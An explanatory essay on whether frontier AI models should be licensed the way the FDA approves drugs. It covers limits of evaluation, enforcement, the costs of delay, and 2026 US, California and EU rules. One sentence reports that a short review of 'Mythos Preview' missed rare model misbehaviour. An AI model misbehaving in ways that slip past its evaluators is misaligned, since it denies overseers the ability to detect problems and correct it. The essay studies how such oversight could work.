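They see a deeper difficulty in not knowing what might go wrong. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, have standard ways to measure it and can estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. With AI, regulators may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, a situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Other disasters may not have occurred to anyone. Before the financial crisis of 2008, US regulators stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but underestimated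 the effect of falling house prices. AI testers can make the same mistake because they also tend to test for dangers people have already imagined.

Evaluation has improved since 2024, mostly in hacking, where testers can now watch a model take over a realistic network. These tests give a regulator solid evidence of what a model can do, but they don't measure how likely someone is to use it to cause a disaster. The Mythos Preview review also showed how easily a short check can miss rare misbehaviour.

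Harm from AI can also spread well beyond the user. Most drugs mainly endanger the people who take them, who can read the warnings and talk to a doctor, but Hugging Face had no such choice. A dangerous model can affect people in countries that never approved it, so Carpenter and Ezell think countries would need to coordinate their rules far more closely than they do for medicines. Otherwise developers could move their laboratories and computers to wherever the rules were weakest.

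Finally, the regulator has to know that a company is developing a model and running the required tests. Hospitals, insurers, patent offices and research funders make it hard to develop a drug in secret, but AI development has few equivalents. The United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

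### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell expect a workable licensing system for AI models to develop gradually, as the FDA's did for drugs. In 1906 Congress let the government inspect most medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them before they went on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Each step relied on better pharmacology and statistics, and often on a crisis that persuaded politicians to act.

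AI regulators could begin in the same way, by requiring developers to register large models, report test results and disclose incidents. Regulators would then learn which definitions work and which tests predict real trouble. Incident reports would be most useful if developers used common categories, so that regulators could combine the reports, but experience in medicine suggests that adopting such categories will take years.

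Some features of the AI industry would make licensing easier to enforce. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that regulators could detect it through the data centres. If training stays expensive, there may be only a few developers to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in such a concentrated industry, which conflicts with the goal of more competition. Cheaper training would open the market to more developers but make it harder to police.

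Weaker rules in some countries might not lead others to relax theirs. European countries once required less evidence for drugs than the United States did, but they moved towards American standards, and many observers now think Europe is stricter.

The weakness of a gradual approach is that regulators learn partly from failures. Drug regulators could correct the rules after early mistakes, but the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to do so. Carpenter and Ezell recognise this problem but don't solve it. This problem is the best argument for letting a regulator stop the most dangerous models before it fully understands how to test them.

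### The objections about cost and delay

Opponents of licensing, including the Cato Institute and other libertarian groups, prefer measures such as liability lawsuits and companies' own rules. Delay is a particular problem for AI because models change so fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a regulator took three months to review each model, OpenAI would have a better one ready before the review ended. Meanwhile, customers couldn't use the new models for tasks such as finding and fixing security flaws.

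An invented example shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that a review takes *m* months, that the model would bring benefits worth *B* in each of them, and that the review has a probability *q* of preventing a disaster that would cost *H*. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the delay pays for itself if

*q* × *H* > *m* × *B*

If a two-month review delays benefits of $1 billion a month and a disaster would cost $100 billion, *q* has to be more than 2 percent for the review to be worth the delay. The FDA can often estimate its equivalent of *q* from earlier drugs and trials. For AI, much of the argument about delay is about the value of *q*. One expert might say 5 percent and another 0.05 percent, and no existing data could show which was closer.

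Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator's decision need not take long. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments, and AI companies already do many of the equivalent tests. Regulators could also borrow the FDA's 30-day limit for objecting to a first human trial. That would limit the delay, but an overworked regulator might run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

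Compliance is hardest for small developers, who have fewer people to run tests and write reports. A law could exempt models well below the frontier. Anthropic, which favours outside governance of the leading developers, suggests letting one safety analysis cover a broad category of models, so that each release would not need its own. This would save time, but someone would have to decide when a new model no longer belongs in the category, which again raises the problem of defining the product.

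The companies' behaviour in 2026 also weakens the claim that any delay would be intolerable. OpenAI paused its largest training run and held back Astra, though no law required it to. A licence would require the same caution from developers who would not have chosen it. It would also let the government impose delays that a company considered unnecessary, as Anthropic considered the Fable 5 order.

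### What governments required in 2026

In May 2026, the Trump administration signalled that it might set up an FDA-style process for new AI models. An order followed, but developers still did not need a licence to release a model. The US government instead intervened in particular cases. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which delayed the model's general release.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors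 may have to start without them. An auditor can tell whether a company followed its own procedures, but under a voluntary agreement it can't forbid a release.

California's law is binding but relies mainly on disclosure. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside testers were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest companies.

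The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more before release. Signatories with the riskiest general-purpose models must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and should go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

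The European code still lets the company decide whether to release a model, though the European Commission can later demand that the company restrict or withdraw it. This resembles American drug law after 1906, when the government could remove most medicines from sale but did not approve them first.

These laws already shape what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, though it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports contain much the same information as the two sets of rules require. If so, a company is likely to keep disclosing this information even if it later loses interest in its voluntary policy.

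### AI medical devices that the FDA has cleared

The FDA already decides whether companies may sell AI software in medical devices, and it often requires much less than a drug trial. Researchers reported in August 2026 that only three of the 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices they examined had been tested on patient outcomes.

The number is low partly because of how clearance works. A company usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes no new clinical trial. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans might compare the software's answers with those of specialists on a set of stored images. This test can show that the software finds tumours, but not that patients live longer when doctors use it, since doctors may ignore correct warnings or order unnecessary operations after false ones.

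The other 1,354 devices may still be safe and useful. An outcome trial would be excessive for software that only measures the size of an organ, and many of the devices leave the final decision to a doctor. But accuracy on stored images is only a substitute for patient outcomes. Comparing each device with an earlier one also lets small differences accumulate, so a new product may be several steps removed from anything researchers tested thoroughly.

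A law that required government clearance for AI models could therefore leave companies doing little more than they do now. A developer might only have to show that its new model scored about as well on safety tests as the previous one. To require something closer to a drug trial, the law would have to specify which harms developers must look for, how many tests they must run under realistic conditions, and what result would keep a model off the market.
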